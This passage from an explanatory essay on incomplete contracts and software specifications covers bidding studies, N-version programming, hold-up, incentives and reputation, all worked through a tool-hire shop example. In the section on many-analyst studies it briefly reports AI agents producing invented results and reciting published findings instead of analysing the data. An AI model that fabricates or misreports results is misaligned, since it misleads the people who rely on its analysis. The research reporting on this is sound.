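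This takes a good deal of effort from the client. Somebody has to use each version for real work soon after it arrives, and somebody with the authority to settle disagreements between users has to stay in the job long enough to do so. The client must also keep the requirements fixed during each stage, and accept at the outset that it does not know exactly what it will get. This might take the shop owner two hours a fortnight, but in a large organisation it is a job for several people. The German financial firm's experience offshore suggests that clients will underestimate the work involved.

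The contract also has to allow for it. Paying for time and materials is the simplest way, since the two sides can then change direction without a change order. But officials who spoke to the House investigators warned that reimbursing a contractor's costs works only if the client manages the contract closely. They also wanted "kill gates", points at which the client can end the contract if the contractor fails an agreed check.

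A client can also buy each stage at a fixed price. Suppose the programmer would charge £3,000 for the whole program, or £660 for each of five stages, with the owner free to stop after any of them. Buying all five stages costs £3,300, because the programmer charges extra for the risk of losing the later work. But an owner who stops after two stages, having seen that the program will never suit the shop, has spent only £1,320. On these invented figures, buying in stages is cheaper on average if the chance of stopping after stage two is above about 15 per cent, even before counting the value of what the owner learns.

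Good comparisons between iterative work and full specification are rare. In *Prototyping Versus Specifying* (1984), Barry Boehm, Terence Gray and Thomas Seewaldt reported a small experiment in which seven teams built the same program. The three teams that started with a prototype needed about 45 per cent less effort than the four that started with a specification, and their programs were easier to learn and use. The specification teams' programs had more coherent designs and were somewhat more functional and robust. These results fit the idea that each method reveals different gaps, but seven teams building one small program are too small a sample to settle much. In the survey of Norwegian software professionals, projects with frequent deliveries and a flexible scope brought clients more benefit, but this may be because better clients are more willing to work that way.

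The FBI later replaced the Virtual Case File with a project called Sentinel, which the Office of the Inspector General's *Pre-Acquisition Planning for and Controls over the Sentinel Case Management System* (2006) describes. It hired a new contractor to deliver the system in four large phases. By August 2010, the FBI had spent $405 million of a $451 million budget and had received two of the four phases. It then took over the work itself, with a smaller team that built and demonstrated the system a little at a time, and opened it to all staff in July 2012. The new method probably helped, but the FBI also started with two finished phases and a decade of experience with its own requirements, and it no longer had to negotiate each change with a contractor.

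Some decisions need to be made before work begins because they are too hard to change later. After the Virtual Case File failed, the inspector general's office advised the FBI to freeze the critical design requirements before signing another contract, according to the office's *Sentinel Audit II*. Menzies and colleagues give the example of an aircraft carrier, whose basic design may be impossible to change once building starts, while the software for its radar displays can develop in small steps. If the owner of the tool-hire shop might open a second branch, the programmer needs to know at the start. A program written for a single shop has one stock list, one set of opening hours and one till, so adding another branch later could mean changing almost every part of it.

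## What the same specification produces in different hands

The owner of the tool-hire shop hired only one programmer, so the owner cannot tell which of the program's features came from the two-page specification and which from the programmer's own choices. Suppose five programmers had built it separately. If their programs charged different fees for the same late drill, then either someone made a mistake or the specification allowed more than one answer. Variation between contractors is therefore a rough measure of how much a specification leaves open. Clients rarely see this variation, because they would have to pay for the same work several times.

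### Thirty-five bids for one website

Simula Research Laboratory, a Norwegian institute, paid to have the same website built several times. It needed the site to keep track of its software researchers' studies. It sent an 11-page specification to 81 companies and received 35 fixed-price bids (Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus, 2009, *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering*). The standard deviation of the bids, a measure of their spread, was about two-thirds of the average bid. For Norwegian road projects in the same price range, it was typically less than a quarter.

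Part of the spread came from the way Simula had asked for prices. Of the 35 companies, 17 had earlier given a rough price for a smaller system, based on a short and incomplete description. Jørgensen and Carelius (2004) report in *An empirical study of software project bidding* that these companies then bid about 70 per cent more than the others for the same final specification. Perhaps they had added a large margin when the description was vague, and removed too little of it when the details arrived. But this difference accounts for only about 14 per cent of the variance in the bids, so most of the spread has other causes.

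A second experiment suggests that first bids depend only loosely on what a specification contains. Jørgensen (2006), in *The Effects of the Format of Software Project Bidding Processes*, asked outsourcing companies in Asia and Eastern Europe to price another program. Some started with the full specification and others with a version that left out several functions. Their first bids averaged $12,589 for the full version and $11,195 for the reduced one, a difference of about $1,400. When Jørgensen then asked them to price the other version, they raised or lowered their bids by about $4,000 on average. The companies seem to have based their first bids on a general idea of what such a program costs, and to have priced individual functions only when asked about them. These averages are uncertain because only 29 companies priced both versions, and their bids for the full one ranged from $2,000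 to $37,000.

The spread of bids is a poor guide to the gaps in a specification, but an unusually low bid may still mean that the contractor has read the specification as requiring less work. In data on 785,326 small projects from an online marketplace, Jørgensen found that choosing contractors who bid 25 per cent below the average was associated with a 9 per cent rise in the frequency of failure, though over-optimism could explain this just as well as a narrower reading of the specification.

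### Four companies build the same system

Simula then hired four of the bidders, chosen to cover a wide range of prices, and paid them about €130,000 in all. Each company supplied a project manager and two developers with similar training and experience. All four used the same programming language and sent the client questions through an issue tracker and e-mail. They learned only at the contract meeting that three other companies would be building the same system.

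All four systems provided the functions in the specification, and people used them for at least two years. The researchers judged reliability by the defects that appeared in use, and usability by a trial in which 18 people carried out three tasks. Two outside experts read the code to judge how easy it would be to maintain. The table lists the companies from cheapest to most expensive. The code sizes come from *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, by Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues.

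| | Company C | Company A | Company B | Company D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to delivery | 79 days | Over 81 days | Over 81 days | 65 days |
| Lines of Java code | 4,983 | 8,205 | 26,679 | 9,960 |
| Reliability | Poor | Good | Good | Fair |
| Usability score | 84 | 113 | 86 | 117 |
| Maintainability, according to the experts | Poor | Good | Poor | Good |

All four companies delivered late, and price was an unreliable guide to quality. Company A was the second cheapest and did well on all three measures of quality. Company B charged more, but its system was over three times as long and the experts thought it would be hard to maintain.

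Company D's price was 6.4 times company C's. But company C needed 155 hours of work from the client's staff, while the others needed 85 to 108. If an hour of the client's time costs €60, company D's system cost only 3.4 times as much overall as company C's.

### How much of the difference came from the document

Usability varied least between the four systems. The standard deviation was 17 per cent of the average for usability, 46 per cent for the first expert's maintainability scores and about 48 per cent for defects weighted by severity. In the specification, Simula asked for an interface similar to its existing website but gave less detail about reliability and maintainability. Anda and colleagues accept that this may have contributed to the pattern, which is consistent with contractors differing most where a specification gives least guidance.

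The percentages make the comparison look stronger than it is. The usability score has no natural zero, so adding 100 points to every system's score would halve its percentage without changing the systems. Each company also built the system only once, so nobody knows how much a second attempt by the same company would have differed from the first, and some of the variation may be chance.

Circumstances within the companies also mattered, and a fuller specification would not have changed most of them. The person who estimated company A's price took no other part in the project, and the price was too low. Halfway through, the project manager considered cancelling to avoid losing more money, but the company finished the work to its usual standard to protect its reputation. Company B took its design method from a textbook, apparently because it thought Simula expected this, and produced a design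 too elaborate for the job. Company D's developers worked full-time in one room, whereas company B's worked part-time in separate offices.

Simula might also have struggled to write a better requirement for maintainability. It later hired six developers to make the same changes to the systems, each working on two. *Questioning software maintenance metrics* (Sjøberg, Anda and Mockus, 2012) compared the effort this took with several standard measures of maintainability, which gave inconsistent results. Only larger size and low cohesion, where unrelated code is grouped together, were strongly associated with more work. By size alone, company C's system should have been the easiest to change, although the experts had rated it poor. A client who had written "the code must score well on a standard maintainability index" would have made the specification more complete without necessarily getting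 code that was easier to maintain.

### Separate programmers, same mistakes

Only one defect appeared in more than one of the four Simula systems. Engineers have long hoped to use such differences through N-version programming, in which several people build the same program separately and the system runs all the versions and uses the answer that most of them give. If the versions fail independently, two will rarely be wrong on the same case.

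Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

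The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Given how often each one failed, only about 126 such cases would be expected if the failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two cases.

In one shared mistake, programmers remembered only one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, that three points can form when they lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson thought the programmers made the same mistakes because they found the same things difficult, and did not blame the specification for any of them. Other researchers had already used an earlier version of the specification, and Knight and Leveson had rewritten it to remove the ambiguities that caused trouble.

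Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment was limited to one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their studies. Knight and Leveson concluded only that using several versions together may be less reliable than the theory predicts, and that using more versions might make up for this.

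Agreement between contractors does not prove to a client that a specification is sound. Contractors can make the same wrong assumption about how a shop works, just as people can overlook the same case in geometry. If the document contains a plain error, such as a mistyped fee, every careful programmer will reproduce it, so comparing their versions will not reveal it.

### Researchers with the same data and question

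In research, a client may supply a dataset and a question and let the analyst choose the method. A group led by Raphael Silberzahn (2018) gave 29 teams the same data on football and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports that 20 teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. In a similar study of immigration and social policy, 73 teams disagreed even about the direction of the effect.

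Bertran and colleagues note that in both studies, what the analysts believed beforehand was not strongly associated with what they found. The disagreement therefore looks more like a result of an open question than of analysts pursuing the answer they wanted. The teams had made different but reasonable decisions about how to prepare the data and which other factors to allow for. (A laboratory that repeats an experiment faces more of these decisions, because it has to produce the data as well.)

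One such study in finance took 343 researchers the equivalent of 27 years of work. Because these studies take so much labor, researchers have begun to use AI agents instead. Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses with four AI models on three datasets, including the football data. They told the agents exactly which quantity to estimate, and a separate AI auditor rejected a third of the analyses for faults such as invented results. Even among the rest, some found a positive effect and others a negative one when testing whether people who watch more television news have less consistent political views. Varying the instructions, for instance by encouraging some agents to look for support for the hypothesis, shifted the conclusions further.

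They then tried a fuller specification by giving agents the method that one of the 29 human teams had documented and allowing them to depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around that team's own result, which suggests that the team's description left little of importance open. However, some of the agreement may have come from memory. The football study is famous, and in pilot runs some agents had recited published findings instead of analysing the data.

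In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 agents ten years of trading data on one US investment fund and asked six questions, including whether trading volume had risen or fallen. Agents that measured volume in dollars found that it rose 6.1 per cent a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell 4.6 per cent. The choice of measure accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the answers. "Volume" was ambiguous in the same way as "late" in the shop's specification, and a better model would not have resolved the ambiguity, because both measures are legitimate.

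The agents nevertheless explored fewer methods than people do. All 150 fitted a trend line to the data, which the wording of their instructions may have encouraged. None tried a method based on relative changes, which 58 per cent of the human teams had used in the finance study that Gao and Xiao took as their model. The two studies used different market data, so the sizes of their spreads are not directly comparable. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) and *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) also describe AI agents reaching different conclusions from the same data, in the second case after researchers had given them opposing beliefs.

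### Building a small part twice

A client can use the same idea on a small scale by giving one piece of a specification to two contractors who do not talk to each other, and studying where their results differ. The shop owner could do this with the late fees, using a short script to run several thousand invented hires through both programs and list those where the fees differ. If the two programmers had read "£10 a day" differently, the list would include drills returned the morning after they were due. The owner would then choose a rule and add it to the specification. Comparing what the programs do is better than comparing their code, since the Simula systems performed the same functions with code that varied fivefold in length.

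Two versions will miss many gaps. Suppose a line has two possible readings, and each contractor independently picks the more common one with probability q. The chance that the two versions differ is

2q(1 − q)

which is 50 per cent when the readings are equally popular. If nine contractors in ten would choose the same reading, the chance falls to 18 per cent, and even ten versions would reveal the gap only about 65 per cent of the time.

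With human contractors, a second version roughly doubles the price, and the client also has to answer two sets of questions and review the differences. If programming the late fees costs £300, paying another £300 to avoid a £150 change order makes no sense, but it might be worthwhile if a wrong reading could cost the shop thousands. A cheaper test is to ask two programmers to work out the late fees for twenty sample hires before either writes any code.

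Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that building N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as building one, and that people have started experimenting with many versions again now that AI has made programs cheap. Gao and Xiao's experiment cost $1,558, or about $10 per agent. At that price, the main expense is the client's time reviewing the differences and deciding what to do about them.

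Comparing the work of several agents reveals an ambiguity only if the agents are different enough to disagree. Gao and Xiao first gave their questions to 150 agents that ran on Anthropic's models, and 60 of them measured volume in shares. When they gave the same questions to 35 agents that ran on OpenAI's models, 34 did. A client who had used only the OpenAI agents would have seen almost no sign that "volume" was ambiguous.

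The agents must also work separately. After Gao and Xiao showed the original agents the five top-rated reports, the spread of answers shrank sharply among agents that settled on the same kind of measure, mostly because they copied the reports. Of the agents that had measured trading volume in dollars, 87 per cent switched to shares, and 68 per cent of those that had measured it in shares switched to dollars.

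Contractors who work separately can still make the same mistake if they all lack the same fact. Two programmers who did not know about the Sunday closing would probably both charge £20 for the sander that came back on Monday, so the mistake would not appear on the list of differences. The owner should therefore also check a few ordinary hires on which the programs agree, including one that runs over a weekend.

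## Bargaining, trust and reputation when the contract has gaps

Two programmers would also deliver matching programs if both had noticed that the shop closes on Sundays and kept quiet, hoping to charge for a change order later. The owner would learn nothing by comparing the programs, and being available to answer questions would not help, because neither programmer would ask about Sundays. A remedy has to change what the programmers stand to gain by keeping quiet.

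### Bargaining over the next change

Suppose the program has run for a year and the owner now wants to add online booking for customers. The original programmer could add this for £200 worth of work. Another programmer would charge £600, because they would first have to learn how the program works. If the owner and the original programmer both know these figures and have equal bargaining power, they will settle halfway, at £400.

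This assumes that another programmer can work on the program. Programmers write and edit source code, but a client may receive only the finished program, which is very hard to alter. If the original programmer has kept the source code, anyone else would have to start again for £3,000. If online booking is worth £2,000 to the shop, the owner would rather go without it than pay that, and the halfway price is then £1,100.

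So far the extra £700 only moves from the shop to the programmer. Hold-up does more damage when the client expects it. Suppose online booking is worth £2,000 if the owner first spends £800 photographing and labelling the tools, and £800 otherwise. The preparation adds £1,200 of value for £800, so it is worth doing. Whether the owner does it depends on who has the source code.

| | Shop has the source code | Only the programmer has it |
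|---|---|---|
| Price of the change, with preparation | £400 | £1,100 |
| Owner's net gain, with preparation | £800 | £100 |
| Price of the change, without preparation | £400 | £500 |
| Owner's net gain, without preparation | £400 | £300 |

An owner who has the source code prepares the tools. Without the code, the owner would lose half of the added £1,200 to the programmer and so doesn't prepare the tools, which leaves the two of them £400 worse off in total.

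Clients can hold up contractors too. IFMR LEAD, an Indian research organisation, describes a field experiment in which shoppers ordered plain and printed pens from wholesalers. For 75 of the orders, the shoppers phoned on the day of delivery, said that their own customer had cancelled, and offered a lower price. A wholesaler can sell plain pens to someone else, but probably not pens with another firm's name on them. The results clearly supported the idea that investments tied to one trading partner matter in contracting. Software written for one shop is a similar investment, because the contractor probably can't sell it to anyone else.

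### Who should own the source code

Grossman, Hart and Moore propose ownership as the answer to hold-up. They call the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open a residual control right, and the asset's owner normally holds it. If the contract doesn't mention online booking, whoever owns the source code decides who may add it and on what terms.

Each party has more reason to invest in an asset it controls, so in this theory the code should belong to the party whose investment matters more, which is not always the client. The programmer might spend £500 adapting the program for other tool-hire shops and earn £2,000 from selling it, but only if free to reuse the code. A power company and a mining company cannot both own the same mine outright, but source code is easier to share. The shop can have a copy and the right to let anyone change it, while the programmer keeps the right to sell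 it elsewhere. The shop owner can probably get these terms cheaply before signing, when other programmers still want the job.

Hold-up can still happen when the client has the source code. Shi and Susarla point out that a contractor can make a system opaque, build it on technology that other contractors do not use, or be slow to share its know-how. In the shop's case, raising the other programmer's price from £600 to £1,000 would raise the halfway price from £400 to £600. The original programmer could therefore spend just under £200 worth of effort making the code harder for others to follow and still gain. The client may find this hard to tell from haste, or from the ordinary difficulty, described by Naur, of learning a program from its documents. As a safeguard, the client can pay a second programmer to make a small change before the original programmer gets the final payment, and see how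 long it takes.

### The right to change the work

A client can also have residual control over work in progress. *Construction Contracts* (Chakravarty and MacLeod, 2006) examines the standard building contracts that the American Institute of Architects has published since 1914. Under the fixed-price version, the contractor decides how to carry out the work. The client can demand minor changes at no charge, such as moving a planned wall a few inches to fit a piano. The client can also demand larger changes but must pay the extra cost, which the contractor has to keep records to prove.

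They illustrate the difference with a client who agrees to pay $5,000, including $1,000 in profit for the painter, to have a house painted pink. After the painter has bought $1,000 of pink paint, the client learns that the neighbourhood allows only light grey and that a pink house would bring a $10,000 fine. If a court would enforce the contract as written, the painter could demand thousands of dollars to switch to grey. If the client could cancel by paying for the lost profit and the wasted paint, the painter would be in a weaker position but could still ask for a share of what the client gains from the switch. Under the standard contract, the painter has to use grey and can charge only for the extra paint, so the painter still earns the expected $1,000 and the client pays only for the mistake.

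This arrangement suits cases where the contractor's costs are easier to measure than the client's benefit. The shop's specification could have let the owner change the fee rules at any time by paying the programmer £40 an hour. The programmer might still exaggerate the hours, but could not ask for a share of what the change was worth to the shop.

### Effort goes where the pay is

A contractor's interests can affect the work even if nobody renegotiates the contract, because the contractor still decides how to divide its time. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, showed that when a client can measure only some parts of a job, paying for those parts can draw effort away from the rest.

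Suppose the programmer has 40 hours left. An hour spent on functions the acceptance test covers is worth £30 to the shop, and an hour spent making the code clear enough for others to change is worth £50, but nobody checks clarity. A programmer on flat pay who takes some pride in the work might spend 20 hours on each, which is worth £1,600. If the owner offers a bonus for every test the program passes, the programmer may spend all 40 hours on the tested functions. The owner then pays more for work worth £1,200.

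This may explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and employees who respond strongly to incentives, a practice that had puzzled economists. A weak incentive can be better than a strong one if part of the work would otherwise suffer. But the client must be able to count on some effort without a reward. A programmer who does as little as possible on flat pay would neglect the clarity of the code with or without a bonus, and the bonus would at least get the functions finished.

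A client can try to measure the neglected part, but Simula's experience with standard measures of maintainability suggests that a poor measure may only shift the neglect elsewhere. The client can also divide the work, paying one person a bonus for functions and another a flat rate to review the code. Letting the programmer keep some rights in the program also helps, because a programmer who hopes to sell it to other shops has a reason to keep the code clear even without a bonus.

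### Doing the minimum

In the original theory of ownership, the parties always reach an efficient deal in the end, and the harm comes only from investments they were afraid to make. Hart and Moore (2008), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, came to find this unconvincing, because if people could always bargain their way to the best outcome, it would be hard to explain why firms need bosses or hierarchies. They proposed that a contract also shapes what each party feels entitled to.

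Hart and Moore distinguish work that satisfies the letter of a contract, which a court can enforce, from work in its spirit, which a court cannot. Their example is a wedding caterer. A judge can establish whether food was served, but not how good the cake was or whether the caterer would talk through the hosts' last-minute worries. Doing the job properly takes little more effort than doing the minimum, so a caterer who feels well treated does it properly. One who feels short-changed holds back some of that effort, which Hart and Moore call shading. The client can shade too, for example by refusing small concessions.

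The risk grows with the number of outcomes a contract permits, because each party feels entitled to the best of them. Suppose the shop's contract lets the two sides agree a price for any extra work between a low of L and a high of H, and they settle on p. The owner hoped for L and feels short-changed by p − L, while the programmer hoped for H and feels short-changed by H − p. If each then costs the other a fraction θ of that sum by shading, the total loss is

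θ(p − L) + θ(H − p) = θ(H − L)

The combined loss does not depend on the price, so a fairer settlement would not reduce it, but a narrower range would. If the range is £100 to £500 and θ is a quarter, the two sides together lose £100 whether they settle on £150 or £300.

Hart and Moore conclude that parties should fix the things they disagree about most, usually the price, and can leave more freedom over the nature of the work. In an ordinary job, for example, the wage is fixed and the employer chooses the tasks. A fixed hourly rate for changes would do much the same for the shop, and unlike a set price for one addition, it would also work for harder additions.

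Shading differs from opportunism because the person who does it doesn't have to gain anything from it. Incomplete specifications make shading easy, since a contractor who wants to do the minimum only has to follow the document exactly. If the owner had haggled the programmer down to £50 for the calendar of closed days, the programmer might have noticed the next odd fee and said nothing.

### An experiment with resentful sellers

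Hart and Moore admitted that their assumptions were strong and asked for experiments. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011) ran one with 328 students in Zurich and reported it in *Contracts as Reference Points*, which shares its name with Hart and Moore's paper.

In each of 15 rounds, a buyer chose between a rigid contract, with one fixed price, and a flexible contract, with a range from which the buyer would later pick. Two sellers competed for the contract in an auction. A computer then set the seller's cost, which was 20 points four times out of five and 80 otherwise. The rigid price was always too low to cover a cost of 80, so at that cost the trade fell through and each side got 10 points. Under a flexible contract, the buyer could pick a price high enough for the trade to go ahead. Finally, the seller chose between normal quality, worth 140 points to the buyer, and low quality, worth 100. Low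 quality cost the seller 5 points more, so a seller who cared only about money would never choose it. If all sellers were like that, buyers would average 93 points from flexible contracts and 86 from rigid ones.

The results were different.

| | Rigid contract | Flexible contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average price when the cost was low | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Share of normal quality when the cost was low | 94% | 75% |
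| Buyer's average payoff | 77.9 | 68.9 |
| Seller's average payoff | 18.1 | 27.2 |

Sellers with flexible contracts earned more but did worse work, which is hard to explain unless they were comparing the price with what the buyer could have paid. Two variations support this reading. When the researchers lowered the top of the price range from 140 to 95, sellers delivered normal quality in 95 per cent of high-cost trades, up from 70 per cent, although they were paid slightly less. When a random draw replaced the auction, normal quality under rigid contracts fell from 94 to 84 per cent, which suggests that people accept a low fixed price more readily if they competed for it.

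The experiment gives only limited support to rigid contracts. Buyers' and sellers' payoffs add up to 96.0 points under a rigid contract and 96.1 under a flexible one, so rigidity mainly moved money from sellers to buyers. Fehr and colleagues say that different parameters, such as a greater chance of a high cost, could reverse which contract is better for buyers. Some sellers also held no grudge, as 27 of the 68 in the main version never delivered low quality.

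The quarrel was also limited to price, whereas in software the two sides often disagree about what the work includes. A later experiment by Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, *How Do Informal Agreements and Renegotiation Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, found that the basic effect persisted when people could make informal promises and renegotiate.

### Reputation among Indian software firms

The students traded anonymously and changed partners every round, so sellers never lost future customers by doing bad work. Banerjee and Duflo (2000), in *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting*, studied contractors who had reputations to protect. Chief executives, senior staff or project managers at 125 Indian custom software firms gave them detailed information on 230 projects.

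Olken's (2008) teaching notes, *Firms and Contracts Lecture 1*, explain the reasoning behind the study. Nobody knows how difficult a program will be until work begins, so projects often cost more than planned, and each side can blame the other. Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor pays for overruns, which tempts the client to behave badly, for instance by asking for extra work and claiming it was part of the original request. Under a time-and-materials contract, the client pays for overruns, so it will agree only if it trusts the contractor. Contractors with better reputations should therefore get more time-and-materials contracts.

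Banerjee and Duflo could not observe reputation directly, so they used signs of it. One was the firm's age, on the theory that bad firms lose customers and close. Others were whether the firm had worked for the client before, whether it had a quality certificate, and whether the client was its parent company.

The pattern broadly fitted the theory. Contractors with signs of a good reputation were more likely to work under time-and-materials contracts and tended to bear a smaller share of overruns after renegotiation. Not every sign of reputation mattered in every comparison, but the general result held after the researchers allowed for differences between projects, clients and firms.

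The results in Olken's notes show no significant link between the signs of reputation and the size of overruns. This is weak evidence against the idea that older firms got easier work, because easier projects should have overrun less, but the estimates are imprecise. The result also fits slightly poorly with the theory, in which bad firms are the ones prone to overruns. Established firms may have been more careful by nature but had less reason to save money when the client was paying.

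Bargaining power is harder to rule out. Gopal and Sivaramakrishnan noted that contractors have on average earned more from time and materials, and an established firm with plenty of customers can insist on it whether or not the client trusts the firm. Knowledge may also explain part of the pattern. A contractor on its second project for a client already knows something about the business, so it leaves fewer gaps and has fewer surprises to argue over. A repeat client might pay by the hour because less can go wrong, rather than because it trusts the contractor to be honest. The study's information also came from the contractors, so it has only their account of who caused each overrun.

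Shi and Susarla, who studied outsourced information technology, add that it matters what a contractor is trusted to do. Contractors known for bargaining fairly over changes were more likely to get fixed-price contracts, where clients worry about haggling. Those known for keeping costs down were more likely to get cost-plus contracts, where the client reimburses costs and so worries about waste.

### Repeated dealing

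A relational contract is an understanding that no court enforces and that both sides keep because they want to go on working together. Olken's notes contain a simple model of when this works. A client pays p for each job. Good work costs the contractor G, and poor work costs nothing. After each job there is a chance λ that the relationship ends for some unrelated reason. A contractor that always does good work can expect 1/λ jobs and earns p − G on each. One that does poor work collects p once, and the client never pays it again. Good work is therefore the better choice if

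(p − G)/λ ≥ p

Suppose each job pays £500 and good work costs £400. If the chance of the relationship ending after each job is 10 per cent, an honest contractor expects to earn £1,000, twice the £500 it could get by cheating. If the chance is 50 per cent, an honest contractor expects only £200 and would do better to cheat. Honesty and cheating earn the same at 20 per cent. Raising the price to £800 would raise that threshold to 50 per cent, while a client who drives the price down to the contractor's costs removes its reason to be honest.

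For a one-off job like the shop's, the contractor's incentive to do good work has to come from other clients, who can provide it if they are likely enough to hear about bad work. A new contractor has no track record, and may have to take its first jobs at a loss to build one.

The model also assumes that the client can recognise poor work. An owner who had not yet noticed the Sunday fees would have hired the same programmer again. One who did notice them might have dropped an honest programmer over a mistake caused by missing information.

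Relational contracts are common in business. Macaulay (1963), in *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies, nearly all with plants in Wisconsin, and six law firms. The companies planned large and unusual deals carefully. When the Empire State Building was sold for $65 million, more than 100 lawyers produced a 400-page contract. But firms often left everyday dealings incompletely planned, and they seldom used the law to settle disputes. Buyers and sellers commonly exchanged printed forms with contradictory terms on the back. Ten of the 12 purchasing agents knew this happened and usually went ahead without resolving the contradictions.

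Macaulay warned that the sample might well be biased, since it included 17 makers of machinery and no food or textile firms. Macaulay later said on the website Indisputably that many studies of manufacturers and their suppliers had largely supported the 1963 article.

Trust did not prevent every problem. Engineers at one maker of car parts had several times ordered expensive machines and carefully specified how to build them, but not what they had to produce. A lawyer and an auditor both told Macaulay that most contract disputes came from ambiguous specifications. Another lawyer was tired of hearing "We can trust old Max" from clients whose real difficulty was reaching an agreement that both sides understood. A programmer as honest as Max would have told the shop about any problem he noticed, but he could not have noticed this one if he had never heard about Sundays.

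Trust can make gaps in contracts more common. Shi and Susarla found that clients and contractors who expected to work together again wrote less complete contracts. These clients and contractors also communicated more during the work, which may make up for the gaps.

### Rules for what nobody wrote down

If a dispute does reach court, a judge has to decide what happens in a situation the contract does not cover. Lawyers call the rules for filling such gaps "default rules" because they apply unless the parties agree otherwise. One common principle is to choose the rule the parties would have chosen if they had thought about it. Most people can then accept the default instead of writing their own term.

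Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in 1989 that a court should sometimes fill a gap in a contract with a rule that one party would dislike. If the party who knows something important does badly under this default, it has a reason to disclose what it knows and ask for different terms. They called such rules penalty defaults.

In the English case *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), a mill stood idle because a carrier was late in delivering its broken crankshaft for replacement. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the mill's lost profits because the carrier had no reason to expect that loss. Under this rule, a customer who could lose an unusually large amount has to tell the carrier in advance, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

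The same rule applies to software. Suppose a day's failure of the booking program would cost most hire shops £200 but this one £5,000 on a holiday weekend. If the programmer is liable only for foreseeable losses, the owner has a reason to mention the weekend and pay for a backup. If the programmer were liable for every loss, the owner could keep quiet and pay the same price as everyone else. The English judge who held that the buyer of a standard system must communicate any special needs applied a similar idea.

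A default rule could also make programmers pay for the rework if they knew about a gap and said nothing, so that silence would no longer be profitable. But the owner would have to prove what the programmer knew, and a programmer who noticed the gap by glancing at the shop's opening hours would leave little evidence. A court could instead make the programmer pay whenever a simple question would have revealed the gap. That would remove the need for this proof and give honest programmers a reason to ask more questions, but they would raise their prices to cover the gaps they missed.

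Penalty defaults also work only if the informed party knows the rule and realises that what it knows is important. A large company with lawyers may manage both. The shop owner had never thought of Sundays as a special need, so he or she would not have mentioned them under any of these rules.

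## Contracting for research

A client who pays for research may have nothing to check the answer against, whereas a wrong late fee is easy to recognise once somebody looks at the bill.

Suppose the owner of the tool-hire shop pays a laboratory £5,000 to find out whether a new grease makes drills last longer. The owner can't specify the result, because finding it is the job. A report that the grease makes no difference could come from a laboratory that did excellent work and saved the owner from buying a useless product, or from one that never tested the drills.

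The owner can therefore learn little from the answer about the effort behind it. Suppose one new grease in five works, and a careful test detects nine in ten of those and never gives a false alarm. A careful laboratory will then report no difference 82 per cent of the time, and a lazy one will always do so. An owner who initially put the chance of laziness at 50 per cent should raise it to only 55 per cent after such a report, which is little reason to withhold payment.

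Paying a laboratory only when it finds a benefit would be worse. A careful laboratory would find one 18 per cent of the time, so it would need a fee of about £28,000 to break even, on average, on £5,000 of work. A dishonest laboratory could collect that fee by inventing a benefit.

The owner would do better to specify the procedure in a protocol, a set of step-by-step instructions for an experiment. It might require the laboratory to run 20 drills with each grease under the same load until they fail and record how many hours each drill lasts. The owner could also send three unlabelled tins: the old grease, the new one, and one known to ruin drills quickly. A laboratory that finds no difference between the three has not tested them properly, and one that guesses has a one in three chance of picking the bad tin. This check also catches an honest laboratory whose method is too crude to detect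 the difference.

All of this depends on the owner knowing what to measure. If the owner asks why the shop's drills keep breaking, the laboratory has to decide what to look at. Builders may be using the drills to mix plaster, which a table of hours would not show.

### What drug companies keep in-house

Drug companies face a similar division whenever they test a drug on people. Since the mid-1980s, they have hired contract research organisations to run parts of their clinical trials. Doctors at hospitals and clinics treat the patients. Clinical monitors recruit and supervise these doctors and check their forms against the patients' records. *Capturing Knowledge within and across Firm Boundaries* (Azoulay, 2004) examined when companies used their own monitors and when they used a contractor's.

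Azoulay separates data production, handling information in existing categories, from knowledge production, creating new categories, hypotheses and explanations. Monitors do both. One biotechnology company was testing a drug for pulmonary hypertension, a life-threatening condition, and could not understand why so few patients were joining the trial. Its monitors noticed that private clinics were recruiting much more slowly than university hospitals. Patients needed a lung biopsy to qualify, and the hospitals could get the result the same day, while the clinics had to send samples away and wait several days. The company replaced the biopsy with a specialised X-ray, and recruitment improved greatly. A monitor who only checked forms would have had no reason to investigate the slow recruitment.

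Azoulay interviewed staff at six drug and biotechnology companies and seven contractors. The contractors' monitors worked on several trials at once, and their bonuses and promotions depended heavily on what managers could count, such as how many forms they checked and how fast they resolved queries. A manager at one large drug company said of these contractors, "Anything beyond the contract you do not get." The companies' own monitors usually worked on one drug at a time, and their managers judged their work as a whole. This largely fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument that strong rewards for countable work draw effort away from everything else.

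Monitors' ignorance of the drug plays a part as well as incentives. A drug company tries to give a follow-up study to a monitor who already knows the drug, while a contractor tends to send whoever is free. Some clients said a contractor had promised experienced staff and then substituted beginners at the last minute. A contract could not prevent this, because neither the client nor a court could tell whether the experienced people had resigned or the contractor had moved them to another client. The German financial firm had made much the same complaint about its software contractors.

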